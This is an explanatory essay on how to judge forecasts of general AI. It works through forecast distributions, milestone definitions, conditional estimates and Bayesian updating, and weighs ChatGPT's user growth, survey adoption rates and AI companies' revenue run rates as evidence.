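# Judging forecasts of general AI by adoption figures and expert opinion

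## What does a forecast of general AI claim, and how does evidence change it?

General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters publish estimates, called timelines, of when it will arrive. Governments and investors use these estimates to make plans, and students use them to choose careers.

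People often argue that general AI must be close because an AI product has a billion users and the people who build such products say general AI is two years away. The argument starts from real facts. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI*, quotes Adam Fry, who leads the consumer version of ChatGPT, as saying that it went from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in two months. The Free Press Journal, in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, dates the lower figure to August 2026 and the higher one to late September. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, now expects general AI in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave an earlier date in his interview with Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reports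 that he said OpenAI would have a system he considers AGI before the end of 2026.

Inferring a date from these facts requires knowing exactly what Hassabis and Altman expect, how sure they are, and how surprising a billion users would be if general AI were still forty years away.

### The median and the rest of the distribution

Nobody can confidently name the year of an unprecedented invention, so a timeline for general AI should spread its probability over many years, including some for "never". The *median year* is the year by which the forecaster thinks general AI is as likely as not to have arrived. It is easy to quote, but it doesn't show how widely the forecaster spreads the probability or how much they assign to "never".

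Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, is probably the best-known forecaster with an early date. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *broad timelines*, looked closely at the distribution Kokotajlo held early in 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The likeliest single year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo put only 27% on arrival by then. His median was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves a tenth of the probability on either side, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median, for AI that transforms the world, is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100. The medians lie eight years apart and Ord's range runs on for much longer, yet both ranges take in every year from about 2029 to 2050. (Kokotajlo's median has since moved about a year and a half earlier, according to the AI Futures Project's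 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group he belongs to.)

The most likely year and the median can differ by a year or more, and journalists have confused them. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. By January 2026 it was the end of 2030. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes the Washington Post for comparing his old most likely year with his new median, which overstated the change in his forecast by about a year.

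Two people can have the same median date for the arrival of general AI and still disagree in ways that matter to a planner. For example, at the end of 2026, Ana and Ben might both have a median of the end of 2035. Ana thinks general AI needs a new idea that someone could have at any time, so for each year that begins without general AI, she gives it about a 7.4% chance of arriving that year. Ben thinks it depends on a build-up of computing power at a predictable pace, so he uses a bell curve centred on the end of 2035 with a standard deviation of three years.

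| Probability of general AI by the end of | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 21% | 2% |
| 2032 | 37% | 16% |
| 2035 | 50% | 50% |
| 2044 | 75% | over 99% |

Ana's probability that general AI arrives in the next three years is nine times Ben's, but a headline that gave both forecasts as "2035" would suggest they agreed. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recommends quoting at least two points of a distribution, such as the years by which arrival is 20% and 80% likely. Those two years would show that Ana's and Ben's forecasts differ.

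### Three milestones that people confuse

A probability has to be the probability of some event, and public statements about AI often don't specify one. At a conference in December 2026, Altman predicted that by the end of 2027 what people expect of AI will have "totally changed", according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). It is hard to think of an outcome that would prove him wrong. Mark Chen, who runs research at OpenAI, estimates that the company has come about 80% of the way to AGI. That figure is an estimate of progress rather than a probability, and as Infobae points out, there is no agreed scale for measuring it. By contrast, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes a prediction by the AI company Anthropic, spells it out precisely enough that it could turn out to be false, and gives it a probability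 of about 6%.

Forecasters who do name an event often name quite different ones. Three common ones are a general AI milestone, an automated coder and full automation of labour. The wording of the general AI milestone below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP repeatedly surveys experts, the public and *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The automated coder milestone comes from the AI Futures Project, and full automation of labour comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

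| Milestone | What has to be true | Physical work included? |
|---|---|---|
| General AI (LEAP's version) | A system on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | No |
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding | No |
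| Full automation of labour | For any occupation, machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply than people | Yes |

The automated coder is by far the narrowest of these milestones. An AI could replace every programmer at OpenAI and still be a poor negotiator or a careless auditor. Reaching the milestone also takes more than writing most of a company's code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that, as of November 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged. Anthropic may still need its programmers to decide what to build and to catch Claude's mistakes, and losing them could hurt the company more than losing Claude. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers at such companies about twice as fast. He estimated that the speed-up would be about twentyfold at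 the automated-coder milestone.

Full automation of labour is at the other end, since it covers every occupation, including plumbers and surgeons. AI Impacts also asked researchers when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The combined median was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, so a reader who confuses these similar-sounding questions can misjudge the forecast by 69 years.

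Even with a careful definition, it can be unclear exactly when AI becomes general. Ord compares general AI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see plainly from the valley, though once they are in the mist they cannot say exactly when they entered it. He mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that existing AI should already count. Ord sets a higher bar but accepts that the question is now debatable. A forecast that gives only a date for "AGI" is therefore less informative in 2026 than it was in 2016.

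### Existing, on sale, in wide use

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models drafted and researchers revised, distinguishes a capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society that may follow. These can come years apart, and forecasters differ in which one they predict a date for.

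Altman predicted that OpenAI will have a system, which it could keep in-house. LEAP's milestone requires that someone sell one at a tolerable price. AI Impacts told the researchers it surveyed to "think feasibility, not adoption". Altman's prediction could therefore come true in December 2026 while LEAP's milestone was still years away, without either side having made a mistake. There has already been a short gap between a model's existence and its public announcement. The AI Futures Project dates the use of Anthropic's model Mythos Preview inside the company to February 24, 2026, and its announcement to April 7, six weeks later.

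Specialists can also confuse capability with deployment. Sarma and colleagues describe the 2116 date for full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the question AI Impacts printed was whether machines *could be built* to do each job, so slow adoption cannot explain the late date unless the respondents also misread the question.

ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users belong at the far end of this sequence because they show wide use of a product that already exists. General AI, on any of the definitions above, is a different and more capable system. The user count is therefore evidence about its arrival only with a further argument about what wide use reveals or funds.

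### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Some forecasters estimate what will happen, while others estimate what would happen if a certain condition were met. People who repeat a conditional estimate tend to leave out the condition.

Members of the AI Futures Project admit that they used to be inconsistent about whether their forecasts allowed for political and other non-technical delays. Their earlier documents implied that the forecasts did, but some members were in practice assuming no such delays. Since August 2026, all their forecasts have been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, which they think is more informative than guessing how much governments might slow it down. Readers therefore can't take these figures directly as the chance that something will happen.

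One member, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance of the automated coder arriving by January 2030 on that condition. Suppose a reader accepts Halstead's technical judgments but sees a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, perhaps from regulation or a loss of funding, and thinks the automated coder would then have only a 20% chance of meeting the date. The reader's unconditional probability is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.48, so the automated coder is slightly less likely than not to arrive by January 2030.

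The median expert in LEAP gives a 50% chance that general AI arrives by 2050, on condition that it arrives before 2100, and an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100. Multiplying the two gives only a 40% unconditional chance by 2050. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The conditional forecast rises from 50% by 2050 to 75% by 2065, so a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians of separate answers, but the unconditional median is clearly several years later than the 2050 that people quote.

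### How an observation moves a forecast

Suppose someone starts with a probability of 20% that general AI arrives before the end of 2030. Call that case "near", and everything later, including never, "far". A new observation comes in. How much it should move the 20% depends on its *likelihood ratio*: how probable the observation is if general AI is near, divided by how probable it is if general AI is far off. The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

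new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

If the probability that general AI is near starts at 20%, the odds are 0.25. An observation then arrives that has a probability of 0.9 if general AI is near and 0.7 if it is far off. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, so the new odds are 0.25 × 1.29 = 0.32, and the new probability is 0.32 / 1.32, or about 24%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 possible worlds, general AI is near in 20, and the observation occurs in 18 of those. General AI is far off in the other 80, and the observation occurs in 56 of those. The observation therefore occurs in 74 worlds, and general AI is near in 18 of them, or about 24%.

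An observation that is five times as likely if general AI is near as if it is not multiplies the odds that it is near by five. Odds of 0.25 become 1.25, which raises the probability from 20% to about 56%.

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often companies reach a billion users in worlds where general AI is decades away. But the arithmetic shows where the everyday inference goes wrong. People see that a hugely popular product is likely if general AI is near (the 0.9), so they take its popularity as confirmation. They rarely ask how likely that popularity would be if general AI were decades away, which matters just as much.

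Evidence of this kind changes the probability more when it is absent than when it is present. With the same inputs, the observation is missing in 2 of the 20 near worlds and 24 of the 80 far ones, so its absence would cut the probability from 20% to about 8%. The AI Futures Project reasons this way about the beliefs of people inside AI companies. If nobody there thought the automated coder possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. The fact that some do must therefore be at least weak evidence for it, though the Project calls it far from conclusive.

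Forecasters have estimated how a much stronger observation would change their forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI progress might soon speed up so much that six years' worth (as much as between 2018 and 2024) would fit into two. Superforecasters gave this an 8% chance. In scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects, they gave it 18%, so they still thought it improbable. The odds rise from 0.087 to 0.22, which means they considered such a feat about 2.5 times as likely if the speed-up is coming as if it is not.

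A likelihood ratio is also specific to one milestone and one date. The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes should change a forecast of the automated coder much more than a forecast of machines that can do every job. "Far" covers dates as different as 2032 and 2090, and strong evidence against 2090 may barely help distinguish 2032 from 2029.

Several weak observations can add up if they are independent. Five of them, each with the ratio of 1.29, would raise the 20% to about 47%. But ChatGPT's user numbers, OpenAI's revenue and Altman's confidence are not independent, because users bring in revenue and Altman has reason to grow more confident as both rise. Multiplying the three ratios together would count much of the same success three times.

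## What do user counts and adoption rates measure?

A weekly user of ChatGPT is someone who used it at least once in the past seven days, so the count includes both people who asked for a single recipe and people who used it to write software from Monday to Friday. OpenAI has published its count of weekly users since 2023. Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) records Altman's figures of 100 million for 2023 and more than 800 million for October 2025. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* gives 500 million for the end of March 2025 and 700 million for that August. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the rest of the series.

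| Period | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Growth at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to October 2024 | 100 million to 250 million | about 170% |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | 250 million to 800 million | 220% |
| October 2025 to late September 2026 | 800 million to 1.2 billion | about 50% |

Growth was fastest in the middle period and has since fallen by about three quarters. The last row averages a slow period and a surge. Between February and August 2026 the count rose from 900 million to 1 billion, a yearly rate of about 23%. It then gained 200 million in two months, a pace that would triple it in a year. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI again gave the figure as more than 1.2 billion on December 2. The surge has probably faded, though the count could have grown by tens of millions without changing the rounded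 figure.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It rose at a roughly steady pace over the same years. Index points and percentages of users are different units, so only changes in pace can be compared, and these don't match. Someone judging by ChatGPT's user count would have concluded that AI progress nearly stopped in the spring of 2026 and sped up sharply again in September.

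### The fastest-growing app

In early 2023 the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, and news reports called it the fastest-growing consumer app in history. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) calls ChatGPT the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly users. It took three years, while Google Maps, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube each took five to eight.

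Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, beat the 2023 record within months of it being set. Meta announced 100 million sign-ups five days after the app's launch in July 2023. Sign-ups are easier to get than monthly users, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but five days is much less than two months. Anyone with an Instagram account could join in a few taps. The app needed no technical advance, because people had been posting short messages on Twitter since 2006.

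The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same comparison in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and mention Pokémon Go as another app that grew at least as fast. They also object to the services chosen for comparison in a popular chart of ChatGPT's first two months. ChatGPT was useful to its first user, while Instagram, Facebook and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends had joined. Spotify was open only by invitation at first, and Netflix charged a subscription for a limited catalogue.

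Their account of ChatGPT's later growth has held up less well. They argue that this kind of growth fades once the people who will try anything with enough buzz have tried the app, and they note that ChatGPT took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. But the count then more than tripled between October 2024 and October 2025, so the slow period was as poor a guide to the following year as the first two months had been.

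If an ordinary messaging app can gain 100 million users in a week, a popular chatbot could easily gain them in two months even if general AI were forty years away. ChatGPT's early growth is therefore about as likely if general AI is far off as if it is near, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### What a growth curve can and can't show

If ChatGPT's count kept growing by 50% a year, it would pass the world's population in less than five years, so the growth has to slow down. The standard description of growth towards a limit is the logistic curve:

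N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

N(t) is the number of users at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the initial proportional growth rate, and t0 is the date at which half of the eventual users have arrived. The proportional growth rate at time t is r(1 − N/K), so when the count reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the rate has fallen by only a tenth.

This makes the ceiling very hard to estimate early on. Suppose two apps both start with 1 million users and at first triple their users every year (r = 1.1), but one has a ceiling of 1 billion users and the other 5 billion.

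| Years after launch | Users in millions, ceiling of 1 billion | Users in millions, ceiling of 5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 26.3 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 196 | 232 |
| 7 | 686 | 1,522 |
| 10 | 983 | 4,610 |

After three years, anyone with these figures could work out r quite accurately, because both apps have roughly tripled their users each year. But their user counts differ by only 2%, which is less than the rounding in a phrase like "over 800 million". The counts are this close because, while N is far below K, the curve is almost exactly N = K·e^(−r·t0) · e^(rt), so K affects the early figures only through the product K·e^(−r·t0). An app with five times the ceiling and a midpoint about a year and a half later has the same product, and therefore almost the same early user counts.

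The ceiling is hard to estimate even for ChatGPT, which is well past its early years. Three counts, each a year apart, are enough to calculate all three constants. If y1, y2 and y3 are the counts turned upside down (1/N), then

1/K = (y1·y3 − y2²) / (y1 + y3 − 2·y2)

A logistic curve fitted to ChatGPT's user counts for August 2024, 2025 and 2026 (roughly 200 million, 700 million and 1 billion) gives a ceiling of about 1.06 billion users. The actual count passed that ceiling within weeks. Fitting the curve to counts from the autumns of the same years (250 million, 800 million and 1.2 billion) gives a ceiling of about 1.32 billion, so one more month of data raised the estimate by about a quarter. The logistic curve assumes that the ceiling is fixed, but OpenAI can change it by altering the product or its price.

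Marketing researchers often use a different model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 and which separates two reasons for adopting a product. If F is the share of the eventual market that has already adopted, new adoption happens at the rate

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The constant p covers people who adopt without regard to other users, for example because they saw an advertisement or a news story. The constant q covers imitation, and the model multiplies it by F because more users means more people to copy. The factor 1 − F shrinks as fewer people are left to adopt. The number of users is mF, where m is the size of the eventual market, equivalent to K.

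The Bass model has the same limitation. With a market of 1 billion people, p = 0.03 and q = 0.4, about 36 million people adopt in the first year. With a market of 5 billion, p = 0.006 and the same q, about 37 million do. New adoption at the start is roughly p times the market size, which is 30 million a year in both cases, so a forecaster can't tell from first-year adoption which market the product is in.

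The model also helps explain why Threads grew so quickly. Meta might raise p tenfold, to 0.3, by promoting an app to everyone on Instagram. With the market still at 1 billion and q at 0.4, first-year adoption would then rise from 36 million to about 300 million, with no change to the product.

### What brings in users

Neither model contains a term for what the product can do. Greater capability might raise K, because more people find a use for the product, or q, because they recommend it to their friends. But price, distribution and publicity affect the same constants, so we can't tell from a user count whether capability or one of these other factors changed.

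In August 2026, as OpenAI announced its billionth weekly user, it gave free accounts unlimited text chat and a better default model, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. Weekly users rose to 1.2 billion in the following weeks. The timing suggests that the changes helped, but the free service became more generous and more capable at the same time, so we can't tell from the increase how much the added capability contributed.

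Distribution probably explains much of the success of ChatGPT's rivals. Meta put its assistant, Meta AI, inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, which already had billions of users. It claimed more than a billion monthly users for the assistant as early as autumn 2025, and Google reported in its summary for August 2026 that a billion people a month use its Gemini app. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, which gives both figures, warns that these monthly counts aren't comparable with ChatGPT's weekly ones. When ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI* claimed that it had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. If OpenAI is right, products with user counts of the same order can differ greatly in how much people use them.

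User growth has also slowed while capability improved. PYMNTS cites a report by The Information that ChatGPT's growth slowed in autumn 2025, after a user backlash against GPT-5 and as competition increased. GPT-5 was stronger than the model it replaced, but many users liked it less. The same report puts the billionth weekly user seven months later than OpenAI had projected, even though OpenAI had far better data for this projection than outsiders do.

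Narayanan and Kapoor report in their newsletter that for almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. During roughly that year, weekly users grew from about 250 million to 700 million. Nearly all of these people were drawn to, and kept using, models less capable than the best OpenAI was selling.

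The user count is still good evidence that AI has passed some threshold of usefulness. Over a billion people would be unlikely to return every week to a chatbot that was no use to them, and no chatbot before 2022 came close to that number. The count is much weaker evidence about how far the technology still has to go, because people will use a product that answers questions very well even if it can't run a department.

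### From reach to depth

Surveys can measure what user counts leave out, such as how often people use AI and for how much of their work. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) report the best-known American series in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. To compare AI with earlier technologies, they copied the questions that the government's Current Population Survey asked about personal computers in 1984 and the internet in 2001, and asked them about generative AI instead, as Deming explained to the Harvard Gazette (2024).

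The October 2025 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that generative AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. The newest version, published in *Management Science* in 2026, finds that it spread faster. Both versions find that overall use, at work and at home, has grown faster than use of either the PC or the internet.

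Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparison ignores how much people use each technology and what it costs to start. A family in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, whereas most people who try a chatbot already own the device they need. They think AI's spread could even prove slower than the PC's if the measure accounted for hours of use. Nobody seems to have made that calculation, but the economists' tracker now publishes figures for the AI side every quarter. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* sets out the three work measures in the table below. The first row comes from Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column by the same team.

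| United States, ages 18 to 64 | Second half of 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which AI assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours that AI saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Dividing assisted hours by weekly users roughly measures how heavily each person uses AI. In 2024 the average weekly user had AI's help for about 14.5% of working hours (4.1 / 28.2), and by 2026 for about 16% (6.3 / 39.2). The number of users at work grew by 39% in that time and use per user by about 11%, so most of the growth in assisted hours came from new people using AI about as much as earlier users had.

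Workers who use AI weekly estimate that it saves them about 2.2 of their 39.2 working hours a week, or 5.6%, but people may be poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found similar savings in a separate survey. Of those who had used AI at work that week, a quarter said it saved them less than an hour and 31% said one to two hours. Daily use is less common than the headline rates suggest. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that a quarter of users use AI daily, though nearly 90% do so every week. The Lab also notes that surveys disagree about whether use at work is rising, and that one team found a recent fall.

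Figures for companies are harder to interpret because the Census Bureau changed its question about AI use in late 2025. The bureau used to ask whether a firm had used AI in producing goods and services in the past two weeks. It now asks about use in any business function, so a firm that uses AI only to draft advertisements can answer yes.

- **Old question:** The share of firms answering yes grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Weighting firms by the number of people they employ, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* found that the share had recently dropped by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall among firms with more than 250 employees.
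- **New question:** About 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, according to Allen.

A chart that joined the 11% to the 18% would show adoption rising by more than 60% in a few weeks because of the change of wording and the weighting. The old series alone had already supported two opposite headlines, depending on whether the writer counted firms or employees and looked at the whole year or the last few months. In November 2025, when fewer than a fifth of firms counted as adopters, about 41% of workers told Bick and his colleagues that they used generative AI for work. Some of the gap must come from employees who use AI whether or not their employer has adopted it.

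In their newest work, the economists measured AI use by task. They surveyed nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026, showed them the ten most important tasks in their occupations, and asked which ones they used AI for. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But among the people who do a given task, the share who use AI for it exceeds half in fewer than 3% of tasks and never exceeds 70%.

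An occupation's rate of AI use, high or low, doesn't show whether AI can do the work. People who do the same task can mostly buy the same models, yet some use AI for it and most don't. The difference must lie in the people and their workplaces, and the economists find that experience with AI predicts use much better than age, education or sex does. Based on common measures of what AI can help with, 61% of medical secretaries would be expected to use it, but only 16.8% do. The economists connect this gap with the sensitive records that medical secretaries handle. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers, by contrast, use AI at about twice the predicted rate (49%).

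### Slow diffusion and fast laboratories

Narayanan and Kapoor have built these observations into a general theory. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides a technology's progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use through society, often with changes to firms, habits and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect the whole process to take decades for AI, as it did for electricity and computers.

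Their main historical case is electrification, which the economist Paul David studied. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Installing electricity didn't make factories much more efficient. The gains came when owners redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also meant training workers differently and giving them more autonomy. Each industry had to learn how to do this by experiment.

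AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. The health software company Epic built a more complex tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting a diagnosis a doctor had already made.

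If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI will affect the economy gradually, but this doesn't imply that general AI is far away, and their essay doesn't claim so. They write that their argument is "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". When disappointment with GPT-5 led new readers to agree with them, they told those readers that they had probably misunderstood their thesis, which is that AI's impact will be slow however good the models become. A forecaster who cites low adoption as a reason to expect general AI late is using their evidence for a conclusion they didn't intend it to support.

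The milestones in most forecasts don't require widespread adoption. LEAP's general AI would count even if no hospital bought it, and the automated coder needs to be used at only one AI company. AI companies also adopt their own products unusually quickly. Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's merged code, while AI assists in about 6% of American working hours. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic writing as oliviahelens makes a related objection to the historical comparison. She argues that AI's impacts may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't establish that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

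One way slow adoption could delay general AI itself is by limiting what AI can learn from practice. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades. The cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but safety limited how much riskier each round could be than the last. Much of what skilled workers know is not written down, so an AI might have to learn it on the job, one industry at a time. If so, low adoption would mean slow learning, and adoption figures would be direct evidence about when general AI will arrive.

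Forecasters with short and long timelines disagree in large part about whether general AI needs this kind of practice. Those with short timelines think that text, simulated tasks and the AI companies' own work can supply most of what a model has to learn, and that AI systems will soon do much of the research themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think the outside world will remain the bottleneck, though they admit in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself. User counts can't settle the question, because they don't show what a model learns from its users.

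### What user growth does support

ChatGPT's growth could still bring general AI closer indirectly, for example by providing data, since developers can learn from conversations where their models fail. But the billionth user's conversations probably add little to those of the first hundred million, and much of the new use is easy for a model. Fry told Kantrowitz that people used to come mainly for help with writing and coding, and that over the past year they have also started looking up people and places and asking about money and health. ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. Agents could provide more useful data. OpenAI's "dots", which browse websites and carry out errands for their users, went on sale to subscribers of the $20-a-month plan in December 2026, and records of their mistakes would resemble the on-the-job practice that Narayanan and Kapoor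 think AI needs.

Demand also leads investors and suppliers to build data centres. Its effect on research is mixed, because OpenAI can't train a new model on chips while it is using them to answer people's questions. OpenAI has 1.2 billion users, about eleven in twelve of whom pay nothing.

User growth can speed up AI development most by bringing in money. Suppose a milestone requires a certain amount of computing power, and a company's supply triples every year. If a surge in users lets the company double its budget at every date from now on, it reaches the required amount log 2 / log 3 = 0.63 years earlier, or between seven and eight months. The rates are illustrative, but with any reasonable figures, doubling the budget moves the date by months or perhaps a year or two. That is too little to move a forecast from 2050 to 2028, and it happens only if new users bring in that much money.

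## Can revenue growth be extrapolated to general AI?

Revenue is better evidence than user counts of how much useful work AI does, because a company that pays for AI usually expects the work to be worth more than the bill, while people can use a free chatbot for years without finding it especially valuable. The two measures can rank companies differently. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI earns most of its money from consumers. Anthropic gets about 85% of its revenue from businesses, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Yet at the end of September 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $71 billion, compared with about $50 billion for OpenAI.

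Revenue also gives forecasters a target to extrapolate towards, whereas no number of users corresponds to general AI. Employers pay many trillions of dollars a year in wages for intellectual work, and AI that could do nearly all of that work could earn a good part of those wages. A forecaster can name a level of revenue that would be hard to reach without general AI and work out when the trend would reach it.

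### What a run rate measures

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies what customers paid for usage in the past 28 days by 13, then adds a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12, as Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. When a company is growing quickly, its run rate is far above its revenue for the past year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for that year was $4.6 billion, according to a leaked prospectus seen by Reuters and cited in Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026).

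The table below uses the run rates that Anthropic announced between the end of 2025 and May 2026, as collected by Willison (2026), and the figure for the start of 2025 from Anthropic (2025). Yearly growth is each period's growth converted to a twelve-month rate, with the May figure dated to the middle of the month.

| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Growth since the row above, at a yearly rate | Basis |
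|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million | | Investment firm's compilation |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | about 11x | Company statement |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 9x | Company statement |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | about 80x | Company statement |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | about 5x | Unnamed source |
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | 1.7x | Company filing |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | about 5x | Company filing |

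Reuters got the July figure from an unnamed source, but the accounts that Anthropic published before its stock market listing in November 2026 support it. Revenue for July to September was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion at a yearly rate, which fits a run rate that rose from $65 billion to $71 billion over the last two months of the quarter. Nobody outside the company has verified the October figure, and because of the 28-day window, one strong month can raise it.

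OpenAI's recent figures are much less reliable, since they all come from unnamed people or from documents that OpenAI hasn't published. In late September, several outlets reported a run rate of nearly $70 billion. On October 8, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. According to Business Today, investors had taken an August figure of $40 billion and added 70% because OpenAI had told them revenue was up by that much. *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) gives another explanation. A person told CNBC that the higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, to make it easier to compare with Anthropic's. If that is right, part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from a difference in accounting.

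### Larsen's argument

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, put forward the simplest extrapolation in 2026:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion a year at the end of 2025, and may keep growing at that rate.
2. When general AI arrives, the leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.
3. So general AI will arrive between the end of 2026, when Anthropic reaches $100 billion on this trend, and the end of 2028, when it reaches $10 trillion.

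Larsen considers AI general when AI research would slow down more without the AIs than without the humans. He takes the argument from revenue growth seriously, but thinks this growth will probably slow. He can still imagine it continuing at its current rate until general AI arrives.

Revenue growth has held up so far. Anthropic's revenue run rate grew ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, including 14% in October, and would reach $100 billion by the end of December if it grew by 11% in both November and December. But the fastest growth was over by May, and more than half of the increase since the end of 2025 had come by the end of July.

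The threshold is harder to defend. Larsen sets the lower limit at $100 billion because he thinks general AI is unlikely to arrive in 2026, so he assumed the early end of his range rather than deriving it from revenue figures. A company can also far exceed $100 billion by selling ordinary goods, as Walmart does with about $700 billion a year.

He sets the upper limit at $10 trillion because that is about a tenth of the world economy. He reasons that if one company earned that much, the whole AI industry would probably earn between half and all of what the world now produces. That estimate seems too high. At the end of September, Anthropic had about 59% of the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI. If it still had that share when it reached $10 trillion, the two companies would together earn $17 trillion, or about a sixth of the world economy. Adding cloud companies and chipmakers would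 raise the total but would count the same money more than once, because Anthropic pays Amazon for computing power and Amazon pays its own suppliers.

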